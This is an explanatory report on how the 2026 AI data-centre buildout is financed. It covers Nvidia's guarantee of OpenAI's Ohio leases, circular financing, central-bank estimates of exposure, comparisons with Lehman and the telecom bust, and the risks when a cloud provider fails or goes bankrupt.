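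In July, *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) described talks about a $250 billion Nvidia guarantee of leases on a $500 billion project. The August agreement covers only a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts and caps Nvidia's liability at $105 billion. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). In return, Nvidia becomes the campus's exclusive chip supplier (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*).

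Bloomberg's story describes Nvidia as agreeing to spend up to $105 billion. Nvidia would spend that money only if OpenAI failed to pay. The guarantee works like this:

1. It takes effect lease by lease, as each lease begins.
2. Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses a payment and does not make it good.
3. The most Nvidia can owe falls over 20 years as OpenAI pays its rent.

If the cap on Nvidia's exposure rises in line with the capacity in use, it will be about $20 billion when the first 0.8 gigawatts open. If all 4.25 gigawatts opened on the same day and the cap then fell evenly, it would drop by $5.25 billion a year, and a default after five years could cost Nvidia up to about $79 billion. The loss could be much smaller if SB Energy found another tenant.

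Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, describing the guarantee as support for "land, power, and shell". The shell is the building without its computers, so the chips are a separate and very large expense. Nvidia filed the contract as a "residual value guaranty", according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, and the public copy hides the tenant's name. Missed payments and insolvency trigger this guarantee, so the label is misleading if it suggests a promise about the building's future price.

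Because of the guarantee, SB Energy's lenders would not necessarily lose money if OpenAI defaulted. Nvidia would have to fail to pay as well. The campus also needs new power plants, and SB Energy said in a statement quoted by Cape Fear Advisors that it has no agreement with any government body on how to fund them.

### When the supplier also finances the customer

Circular financing means that a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. In Ohio, Nvidia owns a stake in the landlord, guarantees the tenant's lease and sells the chips.

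Nvidia has several other arrangements of this kind. In September 2025 it signed a $6.3 billion deal, running into 2032, to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. CoreWeave is a large buyer of Nvidia chips. By July 2026 Nvidia had promised to spend $29 billion on cloud services, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier, according to Hudson Labs. Some of these agreements are with AI cloud companies and include a share of revenue. Nvidia also guarantees up to $3.5 billion of other AI cloud companies' leases.

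Investing in a customer can be cheap for a supplier with high profit margins. Suppose Nvidia invests $30 million in a developer. The developer spends the money at a cloud company, which spends it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in its latest quarter, so the chips cost about $7.5 million to make. Nvidia reports $30 million of sales and about $22.5 million of gross profit, and it still owns the shares. If the developer then fails and the shares become worthless, Nvidia is only about $7.5 million worse off than if it had not invested.

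Guaranteeing a building is riskier for Nvidia. If Nvidia has to pay a landlord $30 million, that money goes towards construction and power, and none of it comes back as new chip orders. Nvidia can offset the loss only with its profit on chips it has already sold.

Circular financing can be reasonable. A supplier with plenty of cash can support a young customer until it has enough paying users, much as car makers lend to people who buy their cars. The supplier also knows better than a bank what its product is worth. But sales financed this way make demand look stronger than it is, and one customer's failure can cause the supplier several losses at once. Nvidia could lose its investment and a buyer, and also have to pay out on a guarantee.

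Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of its revenue is circular. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter to October into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses. Revenue from the second group had nearly tripled in a year, raising its share of the total from about 31% to 44%.

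But many businesses in that group pay with their own money, and some sales to hyperscalers are partly circular. Amazon and Alphabet, for example, own stakes in Anthropic and also rent it computing power. The growth in sales to smaller customers is a reason to look more closely at who is paying, but it is weak evidence that Nvidia is funding its own sales.

### What the central banks counted

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its first detailed estimates of how companies are financing the data-centre boom. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports most of the figures in the table.

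| What the Fed measured | Amount |
|---|---|
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of seven technology firms, mid-2026 | Over $3 trillion |
| Debt issued for advanced computing, by October 2026 | Over $680 billion |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest American banks | Close to $1 trillion |

The seven firms are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Their commitments consist of more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. The total excludes what OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave owe.

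The firms' ordinary debt is smaller. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above $800 billion by midyear, while Lichtenberg quotes Fed governor Michael Barr as expecting it to pass that level by year-end.

The $680 billion of new debt is about five times what companies issued for advanced computing in all of 2023. Such borrowing now makes up about 31% of the high-grade bonds issued by American non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

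The banks' exposure extends well beyond loans to data centres. It includes large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose companies, utilities and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. A bank can therefore have money at stake in a data centre that it never lent to. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, had earlier counted about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, and that commercial estimates are as high as $500 billion.

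The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's total of $4 trillion is larger than the Fed's, but it covers different firms. The two totals can't be added together, and the gap between them does not measure growth.

#### Why $3 trillion is not a forecast of losses

The Fed adds up payments due over many years without discounting them, meaning that it counts a dollar due in 2045 the same as a dollar due tomorrow. The value today of a fixed yearly payment is

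value today = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. A lease that costs $5 billion a year for 20 years adds $100 billion to a total like the Fed's. At an interest rate of 6%, it is worth about $57 billion today. The Fed itself warns that the commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt.

Most of these payments also buy something. A company that pays $5 billion in rent gets the use of a data centre, and it loses money only if the data centre is worth less to it than the rent. Guarantees are different because the guarantor may get nothing more when it pays, but it pays only if someone else defaults. A rough estimate of the expected loss is

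expected loss = chance of default × amount still guaranteed × share not recovered

Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of defaulting on the Ohio leases at some point, the cap has fallen to $60 billion by then, and a new tenant covers half the loss. Nvidia's expected loss is 0.2 × 60 × 0.5, or $6 billion, compared with the $105 billion maximum. These inputs are invented, and nobody has enough history to estimate the real ones well.

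Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven firms' own filings and got a slightly higher figure, $3.18 trillion.

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | 36% |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% |
| Guarantees and similar support for other companies | $115 billion | 4% |

Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee after the date of these filings. Including it raises guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total. Most of the total is what the firms have promised to pay for their own buildings, chips and electricity. Some of it has little to do with AI, because Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts includes content as well as supplies and energy. The Fed has not published its own breakdown, so the newsletter's categories may not exactly match the Fed's.

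Guarantees make up only 7% of the commitments, but the rest also matter to other firms, because landlords and suppliers borrow against the leases and orders. If a hyperscaler tried to renegotiate its leases, its landlords' lenders could lose money even without a guarantee.

Adding the commitments to the debts would also count the same money several times. In the invented chain, the four promises come to 235 a year (100 + 25 + 60 + 50), but only 120 comes in from users, investors and the cloud company's other customers. The 235 is the total amount of promises that depend on that income, and the most anyone could lose in a year is considerably less.

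In a Chicago Booth stress test, Hepp estimates that lenders would lose about $60 billion to $140 billion if investors became much less confident in AI companies' debt. Shareholders could lose $10 trillion or more. The first credit losses would fall mostly on private credit funds, whose investors include pension plans and university endowments, and on insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks would usually have an earlier claim to repayment. These results are only a guide, because Hepp had to estimate the amount of private lending, at about $200 billion. Barr said of the whole market that "it is hard to know where risk resides".

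### Whether the main payers have the cash

The companies in the chain differ widely in their cash-flow health.

Nvidia has the most room to absorb losses. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The $105 billion Ohio cap equals about five months of profit at that rate. But Nvidia's profit comes from selling AI chips, so it would probably fall in any slump severe enough to make OpenAI default.

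Nvidia has also promised its own suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. That is more than 13 times what it cost Nvidia to make the products it sold that quarter, so the company is counting on much higher sales, several more years of strong demand, or both. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The other $150 billion presumably includes the Ohio guarantee. Nvidia's full quarterly report should give the exact breakdown. It was due by 4 December and had not been filed when Cape Fear Advisors checked on 30 November.

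Until 2024, hyperscalers paid for most of their investment with cash from their large businesses outside AI. Hepp puts the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $380 billion in 2025 and expects it to roughly double in 2026, which would put it on course to exceed their operating cash flow. They issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and by the middle of 2026 they had already issued more that year than in all of 2025. Building less would reduce their need to borrow, but they would still owe rent on the leases they have signed.

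Oracle is the most financially stretched of the five. In the year to November 2025, its operations produced about $22 billion of cash and it spent about $35 billion on buildings and equipment, so it had to find about $13 billion elsewhere. Much of its expected growth depends on OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

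OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025, before the Ohio lease, that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualized revenue to reach just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore needs very fast growth, a steady supply of new investment, or contracts it can change.

Anthropic's position is clearer because it has filed accounts with American regulators. Its filing of 2 November 2026, as reported by Fortune, shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

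The same filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments by Anthropic, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. Revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, and another quarter of growth like that would lift the yearly rate to about $100 billion. But growth had already slowed from about 144% in the quarter before, and Anthropic would also have to pay its staff and other costs.

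CoreWeave depends more directly on lenders. In the third quarter of 2025, it had revenue of about $1.36 billion and operating income of $52 million, and owed $311 million in interest. Operating income understates its ability to pay, because it subtracts the falling value of chips that CoreWeave has already bought. Before subtracting that and some other costs, CoreWeave earned about $838 million, more than enough for the interest. But it invested about $1.9 billion that quarter, so it could keep investing at that pace only if lenders or investors supplied more money.

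## How far the comparison with Lehman holds

Lehman could not open for business the morning after its lenders stopped funding it. CoreWeave would have to stop buying chips if it lost its lenders, but it could keep collecting money from its customers. The table lists the ways distress spread in 2008 and the nearest counterpart to each in AI finance.

| How distress spread in 2008 | Closest counterpart in 2026 | How close the match is |
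|---|---|---|
| Direct losses to creditors | Lenders to AI cloud companies and data-centre owners | Close in kind, though many of these lenders use less debt than banks did |
| Funding that could leave overnight | Private credit funds whose investors want their money back | Weak, because most AI debt runs for years |
| Collateral calls | Hedge funds that bought AI shares with borrowed money | Close, but the calls fall mainly on investors, not AI companies |
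| Trapped assets | Data and prepaid computing at a failed provider | Partial |
| Forced sales | Leveraged funds that sell shares and government bonds | Close |
| Doubt about similar firms | Many companies that depend on demand for AI | Close |

### Debt that runs for years

Most debt for AI investment so far has run for more than ten years, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 stability report. A company with $100 billion of debt falling due evenly over ten years would have to repay or renew about $27 million a day on average. Lehman had about $200 billion of repos, many of which it had to renew every morning.

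Long-term debt protects the borrower from a run, but lenders face the risk that a building will lose its tenant long before the loan ends. Most of the money has paid for buildings, and a tenant may leave one that can't support the latest chips. Suppose an owner borrows $10 billion at 6% and repays it in equal yearly instalments over 20 years. After six years it still owes about $8.1 billion. If the tenant then leaves and a new one pays only half the rent the loan requires, that rent can repay only about $4 billion of the debt, with interest.

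Buying chips will require much more borrowing in future. The Bank cites a JPMorgan estimate of more than $2 trillion over five years. Loans that match the short life of a chip would fall due sooner, so AI companies would have to renew their debt more often than they do now.

European Central Bank (ECB) staff see a closer parallel with 2008 in debts that do not appear in companies' accounts. In *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, Lichtenberg (2026) gives the example of Citigroup, which in December 2007 took back $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had set up off its books. The modern example is Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, where the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the joint venture that holds the debt.

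The two cases differ in how quickly the debt could return to the company's balance sheet. Citigroup's vehicles relied heavily on short-term debt, and investors stopped renewing it. Meta's venture issued long-term bonds, so a loss of confidence would lower their price without forcing Meta to find $27 billion that month. The ECB expects such debts to reach companies' balance sheets "gradually" if earnings disappoint. That would weaken the companies' credit ratings over some years, a serious problem but a slower one than Lehman's.

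### Who holds the riskiest debt

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the riskier debt from data-centre projects belongs mainly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies (BDCs), which are American investment companies that lend mostly to smaller firms. AI companies' share of the riskier markets is growing quickly. In the first half of 2026 they issued 41% of new American high-yield bonds, excluding bonds that only refinanced old debt, although they had made up 1% of a leading index at the end of 2025. The Bank of England also cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

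Many of these lenders can absorb larger losses, relative to their assets, than Lehman could. American law generally lets a BDC borrow up to $2 for every $1 of equity. A BDC at that limit would lose all its equity if its assets fell by a third, whereas a fall of about 4% would have been enough to wipe out Lehman's.

Their investors can still leave, though slowly. Many private credit funds for individuals cap withdrawals at about 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors ask for 10%, each gets half of what they asked for, and some may ask for more than they need next time. The cap keeps the fund from having to sell loans quickly, but a fund that pays out more than it takes in has less to lend to the next data centre. These funds were still limiting withdrawals in autumn 2026, and more money was leaving than coming in, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's November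 report.

Life insurers are harder to judge. The same summary puts the largest ones' leverage near its historical high. Most policyholders can't withdraw without a penalty, but AIG's life insurers also looked safe until the banks that had borrowed their bonds wanted their cash back.

Banks are mostly less exposed to the first losses. Suppose a private credit fund owns $100 million of loans and has borrowed $40 million from a bank. If the loans lose 30% of their value, the fund's investors lose half of their $60 million, but the remaining $70 million of assets still covers the bank's loan. Even so, the bank may refuse to renew that loan, which could force the fund to sell assets. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) does not consider European banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI assets material, but warns that trouble could reach them through their links with other financial firms.

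American banks report capital close to record levels, but this slightly overstates their ability to absorb losses. They also have large unrealised losses on bonds and fixed-rate loans, the weakness that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

Investors may not learn much from credit ratings on the new debt. The bonds for Meta's Louisiana project were rated A+ but yielded 6.58%, which is high for that grade. Investors may have doubted the rating, or they may only have wanted extra interest for an unfamiliar and complicated bond.

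### Borrowed money in the stock market

AI companies' shareholders are more exposed to collateral calls than the companies themselves. A fall in market prices alone doesn't trigger Nvidia's guarantee of the Ohio leases, for example, but a hedge fund that has borrowed to buy Nvidia's shares may have to find cash on the day the shares fall.

The Bank of England reports that hedge funds' balances with prime brokers, which finance their share trading, rose by around 40% in a year to a record. The funds' positions had also become more concentrated in chip makers and similar companies. Concentrated positions financed by prime brokers can cause the brokers large losses, as those of Archegos did in 2021.

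Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which multiply the daily return on shares or an index, add to selling automatically. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money and aims for double the market's return, so it holds $200 million of shares. If they fall 5%, it owns $190 million and its investors have $90 million. To get back to double exposure it has to sell $10 million. In general,

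shares to sell = L × (L − 1) × fall in price × investors' money

where L is the multiple the fund promises. American funds of this kind hold about $200 billion. If that were all investors' money in double-return funds, a 5% fall would make them sell $20 billion of shares by the end of the day. That is small beside normal trading in the whole American market, but much of it could fall on a few AI companies.

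A mild test came in November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week before prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but other markets were not much affected. The Bank of England warned that after a larger shock, investors with losses on shares might sell government bonds as well.

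Some evidence supports that concern. In its November report, the Bank of England links part of a recent rise in French government borrowing costs to hedge funds cutting their leverage. As with AI shares, the damage stayed mostly in one market.

### One shared bet on demand

AI companies depend on one another's spending even where no debt connects them. Hyperscalers' orders provide income for chip makers and builders, and the finished data centres let developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell their services. If customers want less AI than expected, all of these companies could lose income at once. Much of that loss would come from their common exposure to demand for AI. There would also be contagion if, for example, a sound data-centre owner could no longer borrow because lenders had lost money on a weak one.

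Shareholders could suffer large losses because AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022. If their shares fell 60% and the rest of the index fell 30%, the index would fall about 45%.

Those who see a danger to the whole system add that nobody can trace all the links. The Bank of England thinks these links make stress increasingly likely to spread. The ECB is concerned that circular financing makes it hard to gauge real customer demand for AI. Fed governor Michael Barr said that off-balance-sheet commitments had grown faster than recorded debt and could increase losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

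Market professionals share the concern. The New York Fed surveyed only 23 of them in the autumn of 2026, and 20 (87%) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) shows that some were thinking of AI-enabled cyberattacks rather than debt.

The hyperscalers' finances are one reason to think the danger is limited. These companies have large businesses outside AI, most have credit ratings of AA− or better, and investors have bought their bonds readily. Companies are also selling shares to pay for construction, and shareholders can't demand that money back. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026.

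But this protection is shrinking. Between December 2025 and July 2026, forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion, while the companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was falling.

On balance, the optimists have the better argument that a crisis would unfold more slowly than Lehman's. AI companies owe little that lenders could demand back overnight, so they have more time to cut spending, find new investors or renegotiate. But a lender that spreads its money over ten AI companies may still lose money on all of them for the same reason, so the pessimists are more convincing about common exposure.

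### What stress tests assume

The Bank of England published a scenario in July 2026 in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had thought. It assumes that:

- American shares fall 45% over six quarters
- the extra interest that companies pay over government debt rises by 3.5 percentage points
- the dollar falls and stays low

A company that had to renew $10 billion of debt would then pay an extra $350 million a year. In the scenario, British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit causes about half of the fall, and lower share prices cause about 36%.

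The Bank concluded that British banks could cope, because they had already passed tests with deeper downturns, including a 5% fall in British output in the 2025 test. Those results are reassuring about a recession caused by AI, but less so about losses on AI loans themselves, which could be concentrated at a few lenders. Government bond markets kept working in the scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if they had not.

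Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) describes a separate Bank of England test of banks and private-market investors under a severe global downturn. The test has two rounds, so that the Bank can examine how one firm's response affects the others. That makes it better suited to finding contagion than a test of each bank alone. The final report is due in early 2027, according to the Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*.

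The US Federal Reserve's yearly stress test covers large banks' exposures, including those to AI. In 2025 the Fed also examined a recession with heavy losses at private credit funds and other non-bank lenders, and found that large banks could withstand it. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said in November 2026 that staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a boom to a disappointment.

The Chicago Booth estimate of lenders' losses is $60 billion to $140 billion. American banks have more than $2 trillion of equity, so even if they bore the whole $140 billion, they would lose less than 7% of their equity on average. A badly exposed bank could lose a larger share, but losses of this size would not by themselves threaten the banking system.

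### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

The Fed compares the data-centre boom with the rush to build internet and telephone networks in the 1990s, and thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the earlier boom. Suppliers helped their customers pay then, too.

By 2000, Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Its Canadian rival Nortel had extended about $3 billion. Many customers were new companies that needed to keep raising money until they had enough users. One of them, Winstar, already owed Lucent about $700 million, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it another $90 million.

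Nvidia's maximum liability in Ohio is also a little under a quarter of its yearly revenue, taking yearly revenue as four times the latest quarter's. But Nvidia keeps more than half of its revenue as profit, while Lucent's margins were thin. The closer similarity is that each supplier could lose a customer's business at the same time as money the customer owed it or money it had guaranteed for the customer.

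The network operator Global Crossing failed in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with more than $100 billion of reported assets, the largest American bankruptcy before Lehman's. Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, counted about $97 billion of defaults on American high-yield bonds that year, almost 13% of the market. Telecom companies accounted for the largest share of the defaults. The head of the American telecoms regulator told Congress that the industry had lost about half a million jobs and $2 trillion of market value.

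Yet no banking panic followed. Only 15 insured American banks failed in 2001 and 2002, and the industry's profits reached a record in 2002. Shareholders and bondholders bore most of the losses, and most of them could not respond by withdrawing cash from a bank or dealer the next morning. House prices were rising, so banks' largest group of loans stayed sound. The Fed also cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001.

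Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, credited CDS and similar contracts with helping to spread the losses among many investors. Six years later, CDS concentrated losses instead, because AIG had sold so many of them. The telecom bust is therefore good evidence that an investment boom can collapse without a banking panic, but not that spreading debt outside banks always makes it safe.

| | Telecoms, 2000 to 2002 | Lehman, 2008 | AI infrastructure, 2026 |
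|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Bonds, bank loans, supplier loans | Repos, other short-term debt | Company cash, bonds, private credit, shares |
| Who bears the first losses | Shareholders, bondholders | Shareholders, unsecured lenders | Shareholders, private credit funds, bondholders |
| Shared weakness | Too many networks for the demand | Mortgages and short-term funding | Dependence on demand for AI |
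| Condition of banks | Strong | Weak | Strong |

AI finance looks more like the telecoms column than the Lehman column, but two differences make the telecoms comparison less comforting. Hedge funds now borrow much more against government bonds. Central banks might also find it harder to cut interest rates quickly, because energy prices have raised inflation and, according to the ECB, major central banks are already tightening policy.

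### When a provider stops serving

A company that pays every bill on time can still harm its customers if its computers stop working. This happened to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on the night of 19 October 2025 at its main group of data centres in Virginia.

According to Amazon, two automated programs tried to update the same internet address record at almost the same time, and the record ended up blank. Other systems used that record to find DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. The database was still running, but those systems could no longer find it. Engineers restored the record in under three hours. By then AWS was struggling to start new virtual servers and to direct traffic between existing ones, and it did not fully recover until the following afternoon.

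The outage affected services as different as Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and several British banks. A company with no Amazon contract could also lose service if one of its suppliers used AWS.

An outage differs from a missed payment in two ways. Equity and cash do not keep a customer's website online, so a rich company can go offline as quickly as a poor one. The harm also usually ends when service returns, whereas a bad debt stays unpaid. An outage can still cause missed payments if it stops a bank's customers from sending money that others are waiting for.

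Suppose a service needs ten suppliers, each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. All ten work at once only 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, of the time, so the service is down for about 87 hours a year. If one supplier has a second, independent copy that is also available 99.9% of the time, both copies are down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But if both turn out to depend on the same data centre, they are down together for almost nine hours a year.

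### Bankruptcy without a shutdown

A provider that runs out of money does not have to switch off its computers. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company can keep operating while it reorganises its debts:

1. The filing stops most creditors from collecting old debts or taking the company's property without the court's permission.
2. The company can borrow new money, often by promising the new lender repayment before older ones.
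3. It chooses which contracts to keep. To keep a lease, it has to make up missed payments and go on paying rent.
4. Creditors vote on a plan to reduce the debts, exchange them for shares or sell the business.

Customers and suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because the company has filed, a protection that did not cover Lehman's derivatives.

WorldCom carried calls and internet traffic throughout its 21 months in bankruptcy. Core Scientific, which ran data centres for mining bitcoin, is an example closer to AI infrastructure. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, kept operating, and emerged in January 2024. Later that year it signed long-term contracts to house CoreWeave's chips.

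The company is likely to keep serving customers only if its business earns more than it costs to run. It still has to pay for electricity and staff, and if another firm owns its chips, it must pay rent to keep them. It can also end a contract that loses money, leaving the customer with an unsecured claim for damages. Customers could also lose money they have prepaid. CoreWeave has told investors that customers typically pay 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance.

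Some providers do close. In September 2013 the storage company Nirvanix gave customers two weeks to retrieve their data, then extended the deadline to about a month. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 1 October.

### What customers need in order to switch

Moving the data alone can take longer than two weeks. The time is

transfer time = amount of data / speed of the connection

A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about nine days to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Two petabytes take more than 18 days, so a Nirvanix customer with that much data would have missed the first deadline. A customer that already keeps a copy elsewhere can avoid the wait.

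It also needs software that runs on the new provider's systems, staff who have practised the move, and enough spare capacity at that provider. If a provider with a share s of the market closes, the others need to expand by s / (1 − s) to replace it, which is about 11% for a 10% share and 43% for a 30% share. Rivals could not find that much spare capacity in a day, and the Bank of England reports that AI chips are already in short supply.

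Closed AI models add another difficulty because customers can use them only where the developer offers them, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on any suitable computers. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which protects users if one cloud fails, but not if Anthropic stops providing the model. Users would then have to test another model and probably rewrite some of their instructions.

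Few companies have practised any of this by changing cloud provider. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year. European Union rules now require providers to help customers leave, normally within 30 days after a notice period of up to two months. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching.

### Rules for critical providers

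Financial regulators have begun to supervise technology companies that many banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have a plan for leaving an important provider and contracts that let them do so. European supervisors can also inspect providers they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or CoreWeave.

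Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury decides which companies it covers, and those companies have to test their services, report serious incidents and plan for a service ending. The rules took effect in January 2025, but in July 2026 the Bank of England was still stressing the need to put them into operation. American bank regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks, but they have no equivalent public list of critical cloud providers.

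The European and British rules deal mainly with whether a service keeps working. They do not make a cloud company hold capital against its debts, as a bank must, or limit how much it can borrow. Their main purpose is to protect the financial system, so a hospital or retailer that uses the same data centre benefits only indirectly.
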